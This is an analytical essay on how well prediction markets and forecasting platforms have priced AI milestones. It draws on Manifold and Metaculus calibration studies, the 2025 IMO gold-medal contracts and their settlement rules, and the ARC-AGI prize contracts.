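Its evidence that forecasting skill doesn't transfer is less persuasive. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, still disagreed with subject experts about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. The two groups can't both have been right, but we can't tell from their disagreement which was wrong or whether a good short-term record is useless.

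Le takes a more moderate position. He concludes that "raw prices should not be treated as context-free probabilities", because the correction they need depends on the subject, the time left and the size of trades. On this view, settled contracts can still help interpret AGI prices if they are similar enough.

Other critics question the usefulness of forecasts more than their accuracy. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* says that forecasting "hasn't proven very useful", although its author was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and won several bets on AI. Even Alexander has lost some of his enthusiasm. In January 2026, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the boom in prediction markets was "mostly degenerate gambling", and Asterisk quotes him as saying, "I don't feel revolutionized".

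Someone persuaded by these objections would not trade the AGI contract or cite its price as the odds of AGI. They would see the 13-cent price as what a small group of people paid for a bet under one rule, and would look for evidence in AI research instead. The Asterisk author suggests asking a chatbot, and predicts that readers will prefer its answer "even if it is less accurate".

### Five points of disagreement

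People who would buy at 13 cents think Yes outcomes came more often than past prices implied, and people who would sell think they came less often. Both could be right about different contracts. Reaching a benchmark threshold mostly requires a good enough model, whereas launching a nationwide driverless taxi service also requires vehicles, permits and a company willing to accept the risk. An average across all AI contracts could therefore hide two opposite errors. OpenAI's announcement depends on a decision by its executives, so it isn't obvious which group of contracts it belongs with.

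They also disagree about where accuracy comes from. The case for trusting prices depends on traders forecasting from public evidence. Asterisk suspects that for most short questions "the right insiders do probably have decisively better information", and notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. An employee may know next week's release date, but nobody at OpenAI knows what it will have built by 2029. AGI contracts are worded around an *announcement*, which insiders would know about in advance, so the price could become very accurate in the last few days after being a guess for years.

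Observers also disagree about how much a contract's wording matters. In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in nearly a dozen robotaxis in Austin. Yet people who had bet on a June launch stood to lose on Polymarket, where traders had wagered $7.2 million, according to Fortune (2025). Gizmodo explains that Tesla had opened the service to selected riders but not to the general public. If many AI contracts settled on distinctions like this, traders' records would partly reflect their skill at reading rules, so a bad record wouldn't prove that they misunderstood AI.

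Trusting an AGI price also means assuming that markets are accurate years before they settle. The earliest prices that Asterisk's author examined were from 90 days before settlement. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract for the end of 2029 had more than 1,300 days left. Accuracy three months ahead may be weak evidence of accuracy more than three years ahead.

The remaining dispute is about how much such a small sample can prove. Metaculus simulated its 64 AI questions as if the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the score was still worse than the actual 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. Its staff concluded that they could neither claim perfect calibration nor rule it out. They also warned that a good record across all their AI questions wouldn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

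Luck affects single cases even more. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If one more of the problems had been as hard as the sixth, the same systems would probably have missed gold, and traders who doubted them would have looked like good forecasters.

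## How AI questions as a whole have settled against their prices

Luck can decide a single olympiad question, but it matters less across thousands of questions. The largest pool of settled AI questions is on Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, posted in August 2026, compared prices with outcomes across the site, including 4,215 markets that users had tagged "ai". Prices on AI questions predicted outcomes about as well as prices on most other subjects did, poorly when a market opened and fairly well near its end. The author later withdrew the post because of a flaw in the method, so its numbers should be treated with some caution.

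### Manifold's AI markets

The study used Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to download Manifold's settled yes-or-no markets and their price histories. For each market, it took the price three days after opening, halfway between opening and resolution, and three days before resolution. It left out the roughly one-third of markets that lasted less than a week or drew fewer than three traders.

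Across the whole site, prices were too high. The average price exceeded the share of markets that resolved Yes by about 8 percentage points three days after opening, 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before the end. About 36% of markets resolved Yes, so the average early price must have been around 44%. An earlier essay, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, also argued that Manifold's prices lean towards Yes, so the lean probably isn't specific to this sample.

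The study also gave skill scores for the 100 most common topics. This table shows the topics closest to AI milestones, with American politics for comparison.

| Tag on Manifold | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
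| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| llms | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| competition-math | 359 | 44.0% | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| tesla | 432 | 31.9% | 0.073 | 0.355 | 0.684 |

A forecaster who always quoted the "ai" row's base rate of 31.8% would have a Brier score of 0.318 × 0.682, or about 0.217. Traders' early prices had a skill of 0.165, which means their Brier score was 16.5% lower, at 0.217 × 0.835, or about 0.181. The score improved to 0.149 by the halfway point and 0.079 three days before resolution.

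The "ai" tag ranks 42nd of the 100 topics for early skill, almost level with the general tag for sport. Manifold's traders predicted politics better, but AI wasn't unusually hard for them. The differences within AI are larger. Prices on questions about OpenAI were more informative from the start than prices on questions about language models in general, perhaps because many questions about one company have an obvious answer. Some of the spread is noise, since the measured skill for a tag with 300 or 400 markets could easily be off by 0.04 or 0.05 by chance.

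Tesla's markets started with almost no skill but had more than the "ai" average by the halfway point. Traders seem to have learned a lot as deadlines approached, as they would if a company's slow preparations showed it would be late. Competition mathematics markets also started badly, and their prices were still poor three days before resolution. Contest results come out all at once, so traders may have had little to learn from beforehand. The tag may also cover human contestants, so its low score may not reflect how well traders forecast AI.

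The lean towards Yes explains little of the error, which came mainly from traders being unable to tell which events would happen. If prices are 8 points too high on average, subtracting 8 points from each lowers the Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064. That would raise the early skill of the "ai" markets from 0.165 to only about 0.19.

The study doesn't give average prices by topic, so we can't tell how far AI prices in particular leaned towards Yes. The site-wide lean probably extends well beyond the 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024, although those were priced badly. Only 16.3% of them resolved Yes, and their early skill score was −0.277, so quoting the base rate would have easily beaten the traders. If traders had given all these markets the same price, that score would imply a price of about 36%, roughly 19 points too high. For the resolutions to produce the whole 8-point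 site-wide gap, they would then have to make up about 40% of the sample, which would limit it to about 15,000 markets. The tags for politics, technology, sport and economics alone add up to more than 18,000, though some markets carry several tags.

This effect may have been stronger or weaker for AI questions. They resolve Yes less often than the site average, so if their early prices also averaged 44%, those prices were about 12 points too high.

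### Prices a year from resolution

The study's most worrying result for AGI contracts is that, in markets that took about a year to resolve, prices three days after opening had almost no forecasting skill. A reader who used the base rate for markets of that length would have done about as well. The author advises trusting a new market with a distant resolution date no more than the base rate.

That advice is hard to follow for AGI because nobody knows the right base rate. All the expired contracts on an OpenAI announcement resolved No, but few people would put the chance of an announcement by 2029 at zero.

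The open AGI contracts are more than three days old, though. Polymarket opened its contract for 2026 in late October 2025, so the 12% price on 3 June 2026 came about halfway through the contract's life. The closest comparison in the table is the halfway skill for AI, which was 0.312. A price with that much skill is useful, but its error is still more than two-thirds of the base-rate forecaster's.

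Prices in the least traded markets also predicted outcomes barely better than the base rate did. Skill rose with trading volume up to about 10,000 mana, with most of the gain coming from the first 1,000, and then leveled off or fell. A commenter suggested that people may trade in the busiest markets for fun rather than because they know the answer. If so, a famous AGI contract could attract a lot of money without becoming much more accurate.

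### Why the author withdrew the study

A reader pointed out that the study has look-ahead bias, because it chose its markets using facts that nobody knew when the prices were set. Someone looking at a three-day-old market can't tell how many traders it will eventually attract or, in many cases, when it will resolve.

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen *by* a certain date. They resolve Yes as soon as it happens but can resolve No only at the deadline, so markets that close quickly are more likely to have resolved Yes. Suppose traders correctly price 100 such questions at 40% on the third day, and 5 of the 40 Yes outcomes arrive before the seventh day. The study would drop those 5 because their markets lasted less than a week. Of the remaining 95 markets, 35 (37%) resolve Yes, so traders appear to have overpriced Yes by 3 points even though their prices were correct.

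Prices taken near resolution are distorted in the opposite direction. A question on whether a company will release a model this year might trade at 30% all summer because nobody knows the release date. If the release comes on 10 September, the study compares the 30% price from 7 September with a Yes. If there is no release, it uses a price from the last days of December, when traders can see that the answer will be No. The late prices therefore look too low for questions that resolve Yes and about right for those that resolve No. Part of the fall in the site-wide gap from 8 points to 1 may come from this choice of dates rather than from traders correcting their mistakes.

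The flaw also affects the finding about markets a year from resolution. If traders correctly give an 80% chance to a release within the year and the release comes in the second month, the study counts the market as short. The group of year-long markets therefore loses many questions on which early confidence was justified and keeps those on which it wasn't. Early prices probably had more skill than the study found, though it is hard to say how much more.

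The author agreed with the criticism and tried to sort markets by their scheduled closing dates instead. This failed because Manifold overwrites the scheduled date when a market resolves early. The author concluded that the remaining fixes would make the results hard to interpret and turned the post back into a draft. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the scores themselves because the same flaw affects every row. They still aren't completely reliable, because the flaw affects a topic full of questions with deadlines, such as AI, more than one full of elections with fixed dates.

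### Metaculus' AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus, which is a forecasting platform rather than a market, reviewed its own AI forecasts more carefully than any market has. Critics had called those forecasts "near chance" based on a Brier score of 0.237, which Metaculus said came from only a small subset of its AI questions. Metaculus pooled 64 yes-or-no questions from four categories, with about 10,500 forecasts, and got the score of 0.207 mentioned earlier.

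Both sides calculated their scores correctly. The conclusion changed because they disagreed about which questions were about AI, and a few dozen questions were enough to move the score by 0.03. Even the larger set includes questions about export bans, funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields, so a good score on it doesn't necessarily mean a good score on questions about AI capability.

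Metaculus also combines the same forecasts into what it calls the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the figure away from 50%. This version scored 0.182. The crowd evidently had more information than its median reflected, and the median may have been weak partly because it was too close to 50%.

The other 88 questions asked for a number or a date, as Metaculus' own AGI question does. Users answer these by spreading probability over the possible values. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats each forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below 10?", "below 11?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172, and Metaculus calculated that a gap that large would occur by chance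 less than once in a thousand times.

Spreading probability evenly over a question's range is a weak baseline, because the question's writer may include values that no informed forecaster would consider. But the result matters here because a set of AGI contracts with different deadlines is also a forecast of a date. Kalshi's prices for 2026, 2027 and 2029 are three points on such a forecast.

On the number questions, moving the forecasts further towards the extremes made them slightly worse, with a score of 0.103. Metaculus' staff explained in the comments that on the questions where the community did worst, it had been too sure of a narrow range, and the adjustment made this worse. So the same crowd could be too cautious about whether something would happen and too confident about the amount or the date. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published a later review limited to AI, so its best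 evidence predates most of the milestones traders have bet on since.

### Whether forecasters expected too much or too little

A lean towards Yes doesn't necessarily mean that traders expect too much of AI, because Yes is the pessimistic answer to some questions, such as whether a model will be late. To find out whether forecasters overestimated progress, someone has to mark which answer to each question would mean faster progress.

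Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 111 questions with prize money that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts for these showed no bias in either direction. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also seemed slightly too optimistic about economic measures such as the value of technology companies, although that result could be chance.

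Buyers of AI contracts can cite the tournament's benchmark questions as evidence that crowds underrate AI, and sellers can cite almost everything else in it as evidence that crowds overrate AI. A question about whether OpenAI will announce AGI isn't much like either group, since the answer depends on the company deciding to make the claim.

Prieto was cautious about the non-benchmark questions. One was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so a wrong forecast there may have little to do with AI. He also noted that most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

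Forecasters who were too optimistic were often badly wrong. More than half of the outcomes below the median forecast fell in the lowest tenth of the predicted probability distribution, compared with the one in five expected from well-calibrated forecasts. About 70% of the forecasts still beat an even spread of probability, but the average score was well below Metaculus' usual level despite the prizes. Unlike the Manifold study, Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead.

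Forecasters may no longer underestimate progress on benchmarks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks on average. They underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This is only one survey covering one year, but it suggests that forecasters' excessive caution before 2023 is not a good enough reason to buy every benchmark contract.

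Prieto also looked at 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier series, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered in 2019 and 2020. His fit amounts to a recalibration slope of about 2.1, meaning their forecasts were too close to 50%. If that slope applied to the AGI contract and the intercept were zero, a price of 13 cents would correspond to a chance of about 2%. But the plausible range for the slope runs from 1.0 to 6.9. At a slope of 1.0, 13 cents would correspond to a 13% chance, so 23 questions aren't enough to justify any correction.

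### The gap in the real-money record

Nobody seems to have published a calibration study of AI or technology contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket, although those venues supply most of the AGI prices that people quote. General calibration studies can't substitute for one, because Le found that the correction to apply to prices varies by subject.

Polymarket's overall record can also look better than it is. *Are prediction markets accurate?*, an interactive page covering more than 7,600 settled Polymarket contracts, splits a question with many possible winners into one contract for each. About three-quarters of the contracts with a price history were priced below 5 cents, and many of these were on candidates that everyone expected to lose. A 1-cent contract that resolves No adds only 0.0001 to the total squared error, so a few thousand of them would make almost any venue look accurate. Each price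 group between 20 and 80 cents has fewer than 35 contracts across all subjects, so a chart for AI alone would have very little data in that range.

The data for a proper study exist. Brier.fyi, a site run by a developer known as wasabipesto, uses public records from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus to compare their accuracy. The difficult part would be deciding which contracts count as being about AI and choosing in advance which dates to take prices from. Those two choices caused trouble for Metaculus' critics and for the Manifold study.

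Until someone does this, applying Manifold's results to real-money venues is risky, partly because those venues' rulings may be more predictable. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, guessed that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets resolve contentiously and that AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus are "a lot worse". The Manifold scores put a rough limit on how much worse. If traders thought either ruling was equally likely and priced the market at 50 cents, it would have a Brier score of 0.25. The "ai" markets averaged 0.079 three days before resolution, so even if every other price had been perfect, no more than about 31% of the rulings could have been that uncertain.

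## Gold medals at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. For more than three years, traders bet on whether an AI would score well enough to win gold. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. By then, Manifold's price had fallen far below its January level. Based on the result, one Manifold contract resolved Yes and another resolved No.

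Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum score is 42. The score needed for gold depends on how hard that year's problems are. Four complete solutions are sometimes enough, but gold took five in 2025.

### A bet worth one bit

The contracts began with a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had long argued about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, gave both men's odds that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those olympiads,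 which is usually the sixth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credit instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", a factor of two, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted both men equally would then have a reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. A commenter objected that doubling anyone's trust was too much for a question on which neither man had spent much effort. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim about doubling to a footnote.

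He also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. "Transformative" roughly means changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. An 8% chance of a rise to 40% implies that he should have lowered his estimate for transformative AI to about 23.7% if AI didn't win gold, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 25%.

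Christiano's odds had started even lower. He raised them after looking at old papers and medal cutoffs, because he realized that an AI could win gold by luck. Some papers have several problems that suit machines, such as geometry and inequalities in three variables, and an AI would get several attempts. A commenter who had served on the jury of another contest pointed to the 2015 paper, where he thought a specialized program could score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

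Both systems that won gold in 2025 scored 35 points and failed the sixth problem. They were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, whereas Christiano had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover, so someone could have won a bet on Yes and still been wrong about how AI would win gold.

### Three years of prices on Manifold

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2022, a trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, which was still well above the two men's forecasts of 16% and 8%. The answer was Yes, so 40% was the most accurate of the three, with a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.71 for 16% and 0.85 for 8%.

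That early price may partly reflect traders' reluctance to sell. The trader who pushed it down called the bet "a steal on the merits" but complained that it would mostly lock up money for years. The market's creator agreed that distant questions have this problem and suggested small interest-free loans as one remedy. If this problem kept sceptics away, the price could have been high even if buyers had no special insight.

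The first big jump came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. Simon Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes the company's explanation that people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. A trader posted the announcement on Manifold with the words "It's over", and the site showed a 30-point rise beside the post.

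In September 2024, OpenAI described a model that could spend more time on harder problems. Traders pointed out that such models might reach gold without being built for mathematics. By January 2025, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the price was around 85%. Some traders thought this was an overreaction. One commented on Manifold that o3 "completely sucks at olympiads", and another noted there that the July rise had come from DeepMind's AlphaProof, which hadn't "made any noise" since.

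A second Manifold contract covered only the 2025 olympiad. Its rules required the AI to meet the human time limits, stay off the internet and not have seen the problems beforehand, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. Surviving copies of the page show the price falling from 69% with 142 traders to 52% with 216, 44% with 294 and 43% with 329. The number of traders in a market can only grow, so copies with more traders are later.

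Part of this decline came in the spring, amid bad news about models' ability to write proofs. Leading language models scored below 5% on the March 2025 US olympiad, which helps select the American team. A trader on Manifold explained that companies had trained these models on problems with short answers, so the models learned shortcuts that fail when a grader reads the whole argument. Google's Gemini 2.5 then scored about 25% on the same problems, but it was tested two weeks after the exam, and a sceptic hinted that it might already have seen them.

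The bet market also fell, to 45% in mid-2025. One trader later recalled a price of about 50% a week before OpenAI's announcement and about 26% just before it. Another remembered "like 40%" just before. The low point is uncertain, but both traders remembered a price below 50% just before the announcement. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), written three days after the announcement, also says that prediction markets "thought gold this year was unlikely".

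Prices usually become more accurate as the outcome approaches, but here they became less accurate. January's 85% has a Brier score of about 0.02, and a price of 26% in the last week has a score of 0.55. If the 26% is right, even the 40% at which a trader sold in 2022 was a better forecast than the market price in the last few days.

A swing of that size would matter to anyone who used the olympiad to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. If we keep Christiano's 2022 figures fixed, a price of 85% implies about a 38% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and a price of 26% implies about 28%. The estimate would have dropped ten points in the first half of 2025 and then risen twelve points in July.

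### What traders made of the silence

For the contract to resolve Yes, a company had to have a capable system and be willing to enter it under the right conditions. A trader who stayed out of the market said on Manifold that the two biggest uncertainties were whether the organizers would choose problems that were hard for AI and "whether top AI orgs will invest a lot" in the olympiad. Another user thought a company might care more about a high score than about the time limit, so the market could resolve No despite an impressive result.

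According to the trader who recalled the slide to 26%, the price fell because there was no news of anyone trying. Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely an attempt was to become public. Suppose traders thought a serious attempt would succeed 70% of the time. A price of 50% then implies a 71% chance of an attempt, and a price of 26% implies a 37% chance. A week without news justifies that drop only if traders thought an attempt had about a three-in-four chance of becoming public within the week.

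Traders had little reason to expect a quick announcement. The contest papers were scheduled for 15 and 16 July, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, and the organizers had asked AI companies not to publish results straight away. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* explains that Google waited until Monday 21 July for this reason. So a company that had won gold and was cooperating with the organizers would have been silent during the week when traders took silence as bad news.

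OpenAI's attempt was also easy to miss. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a team of three people who did the work in two months. Willison quotes a statement from inside the company that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". If the two months ended with the contest, the team started around mid-May, so traders who saw no sign of an OpenAI attempt in April may have been right.

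The fall in price therefore looks like a mistake in its last week, but not necessarily in the spring. Traders in the contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI also have to infer a company's plans from what it chooses to make public.

### One result under several rules

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July 2025. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its experimental model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. Willison reported that Google announced the same score on the same five problems two days later. The olympiad's graders had certified Google's solutions, while OpenAI had made its claim independently.

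Manifold's market on the bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's claim, although the commenter who reported this doubted that the claim yet met the bet's standards. Christiano had already told Manifold's traders what he would accept. A company could grade its own proofs if the conclusion looked defensible, but partial solutions wouldn't count. The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The market resolved Yes before mid-November 2025, after Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded.

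Traders had argued about this rule too. In January, one thought that a high score by o3 on the 2024 paper should count, as long as the model hadn't seen the problems. Another bought 10,000 mana of No while arguing that it shouldn't. The two were pricing different events in the same market until Christiano settled the point by telling Manifold's users that he would now judge only the 2025 contest.

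Manifold had also listed a version of the bet market with cash prizes, as part of a trial, but annulled it in December 2024. Asked why, the company replied on Manifold that the criteria were "not really good enough" and that it had created the cash version "in haste". The play-money market continued under the same description. Manifold evidently thought that traders with cash at stake needed a firmer rule than the judgement of the two men who had made the bet.

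A narrower contract on the same site had the opposite outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that people outside the company had been able to run the model and produce the solutions. OpenAI and Google had both used models that the public couldn't yet use, and the contract, which had 35 traders, resolved No on 29 July. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* also accepted a model that its makers had described in detail in a paper before the contest. That contract traded at 6%.

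Polymarket's contract had far more money in it than any of these. Accrue's tracking page, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, shows $1 million of trading, and Struct, which lists individual trades, shows 929 traders. The rule's opening condition for a Yes is that "any AI gets a gold medal", but the test that follows is whether either of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, demonstrates that an AI has won "the challenge/prize".

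Both sources set conditions that the July results didn't meet. The Grand Challenge requires the AI's makers to publish its code before the first day of the contest, and it expects proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, also requires the model to be shared publicly. OpenAI said it didn't plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Polymarket's contract last traded at a tenth of a cent for Yes, so it almost certainly resolved to No.

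Yudkowsky noticed this problem before anyone could trade on it. When he learned about the open-source condition, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a No even if the capability existed, and he restated his forecast in terms of capability alone.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* was a similar contract for 2025, with $88,019 of trading and Yes at 30 cents around April. Its background text discusses whether training on old olympiad problems is fair but doesn't mention open code. The outcome depended on verification from the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets. It is unclear how Kalshi ruled, but No would be the natural result with the same two bodies as judges.

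The following November, Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same rule. The olympiad took place in Shanghai from 10 to 20 July 2026 (Mathematical Association of America, *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO*, 2026). Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* shows Yes trading mostly between 60 and 72 cents in May. Orrery's *The market moved* records a price of 82 cents in mid-June and 57 cents in late July. By late August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed 15% in one place and 22% in another.

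| Contract | What counts as a Yes | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold-medal score | 45%, mid-2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | People outside the company can run the model | not recorded | No |
| Kalshi, 2025 | The Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets verify it | 30%, about April 2025 | unclear |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows a win | 0.1%, last trades | almost certainly No |
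| Polymarket, 2026 | The same as for 2025 | 82%, mid-June 2026 | open until 31 December 2026 |

### An error about ability or a fair price for a narrow rule

When traders compared venues in spring 2025, one noted on Manifold that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the lower prices were "probably about an open source AI getting gold". If both prices were right, we can estimate how much of a handicap traders saw in the narrower rule:

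P(narrow Yes) = P(gold-medal score) × P(the rule counts it, given such a score)

Dividing the 30% price by a 70% chance of the score gives about a 43% chance that a system with that score would satisfy the rule. So traders with money at stake may have been as optimistic about AI as Manifold's users were, but doubtful that a successful system would satisfy the rule. The calculation is rough because different people were trading on the two sites, and some of those paying 30 cents may not have read the rule.

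In July 2025, two AI systems reached gold-medal standard, but neither met the rule's conditions. A buyer of No at 70 cents on Polymarket would have made money, but anyone who had quoted the 30% as the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard would have been badly wrong. The low real-money price is therefore poor evidence that traders underestimated AI.

Manifold's low price is harder to excuse, because neither of its two main contracts required open code. Some of its users clearly underestimated the technology. One wrote that AI couldn't develop the necessary "level of interpretation" within a year. Another cited a study by Apple researchers as evidence that language models can't reason mathematically.

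But the evidence about ability had mostly improved while the price was falling. In May 2025, Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's US olympiad, and in an article published after the contest, Epoch AI judged that the ability to solve easy and medium problems was "nothing new". A trader who considered only mathematical ability would have had little reason to lower their estimate from 85% in January to below 50% in July. Worries about whether anyone would enter explain the timing better, although the models' poor proofs in the spring must also have contributed.

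Both systems scored only just enough for gold, so luck makes it harder to blame the traders. They had to allow for an unusually hard paper, a missed time limit and the chance that nobody would enter, so the price should have been some way below the probability that AI could solve typical olympiad problems. We can't tell from one contest how far below.

The 2026 contract shows that traders can also misprice a narrow rule. If its price had been a forecast of AI's mathematical ability, it should have stayed high after the Shanghai olympiad. According to a machine-written summary on Polymarket, several models scored a perfect 42. That claim needs independent confirmation, but the same summary attributes the low price to doubts about whether such scores count, not to any failure on the problems. Traders who bought at 82 cents had a clear warning, because AI systems had already reached gold in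 2025 without satisfying the same rule.

Very little money supported that price. In the week up to mid-June, one pseudonymous trader bought the No side of every trade that Struct lists, mostly at 18 cents a share, for less than $13 in total. By late August, those shares were worth around 80 cents each. That is a large percentage gain, but it would have earned the trader only about $45, which helps explain why better-informed people hadn't bothered to correct the price. The price may have been defensible if buyers expected someone to enter an open model in 2026, and the contract can still resolve Yes before the end of the year.

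Christiano's second forecast, about the hardest problem, got much less attention than the bet on gold. Both systems failed the sixth problem in 2025, so neither result counted against his 4% estimate for that problem. In 2022, he had written that gold without the hardest problems would change his views in the same direction but by less. By his own terms, the Yes resolution on Manifold didn't justify the full rise from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040.

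## The ARC Prize and ARC-AGI score thresholds

Polymarket's olympiad contract depended on organizations that required published code, so two gold-medal scores didn't count. The ARC Prize also requires published code and tightly limits computing costs. People who bet on a high winning score in 2025 lost, even though commercial models were improving quickly on the same kind of puzzle.

### The puzzles and the prize

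ARC-AGI is a series of tests of whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, use small coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle has two to six pairs of grids that demonstrate a hidden rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape. The system gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and only an exact match counts. The average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

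The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a yearly contest on these puzzles. In 2024 and 2025, it offered a grand prize to the first team to score 85% on a private set. Winners have to publish their code, and since 2025 they have had to share it before seeing their final score. Entries run offline with about $50 of computing, or 42 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a separate public leaderboard that accepts closed commercial models and has internet access and looser spending limits. Testing those models means sending puzzles to outside companies, so the leaderboard uses its own "semi-private" set to keep the contest's puzzles secret.

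A company can therefore top the leaderboard without being able to win the prize. ARC Prize planned from the start that if someone beat the test privately, the prize would stay open until somebody reproduced the work in public.

### How o3 separated the two scores

Until late 2024, the top scores in the contest and on the public leaderboard were almost the same. The winning contest entry that year scored 53.5%, and the best new submission to the leaderboard scored 53.6%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model. ARC Prize lists scores of 75.7% on the semi-private set and 82.8% on public puzzles, and a run with far more computing power reached about 88%.

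Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved that day. Its median forecast had been July 2026, more than 18 months too late, but only four people had taken part. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* used the same threshold but had a spending limit of roughly $10,000. Its answer for 1 January 2025 resolved No because the cheaper o3 run had missed 85% and the run that passed it had exceeded the limit. One trader who sold at a loss regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

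More surprisingly, the price of the prize contract fell after the o3 announcement, even though AI systems had just become much better at the puzzles. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% a few days before the announcement, 32% by late February 2025, and 29% by mid-March.

The fall makes sense given the contract's rule, which required 85% on the original private set. Traders already suspected that the organizers would switch to harder puzzles, and one wrote that a switch without warning would be "really unfair" to people who had put a lot of work into solutions. The organizers introduced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and moved the contest to it. A strong result from o3 may have made the bet less likely to pay off, by giving the organizers a reason to replace the test.

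### Prices before the 2025 results

Only one of the contracts below has a surviving price at all three horizons. The prices come from stored copies of Manifold's pages, and a copy may have been saved earlier than the date for which its price is listed.

| Contract on Manifold | About six months before | About three months before | One to two months before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ARC-AGI-2 entry scores at least 50% | 21% (7 June) | 16% (13 September) | 6% (30 October) | No, 5 December 2025 |
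| Grand prize claimed before January 2026 | no record | 8% (13 September) | 9% (24 November) | prize unclaimed |
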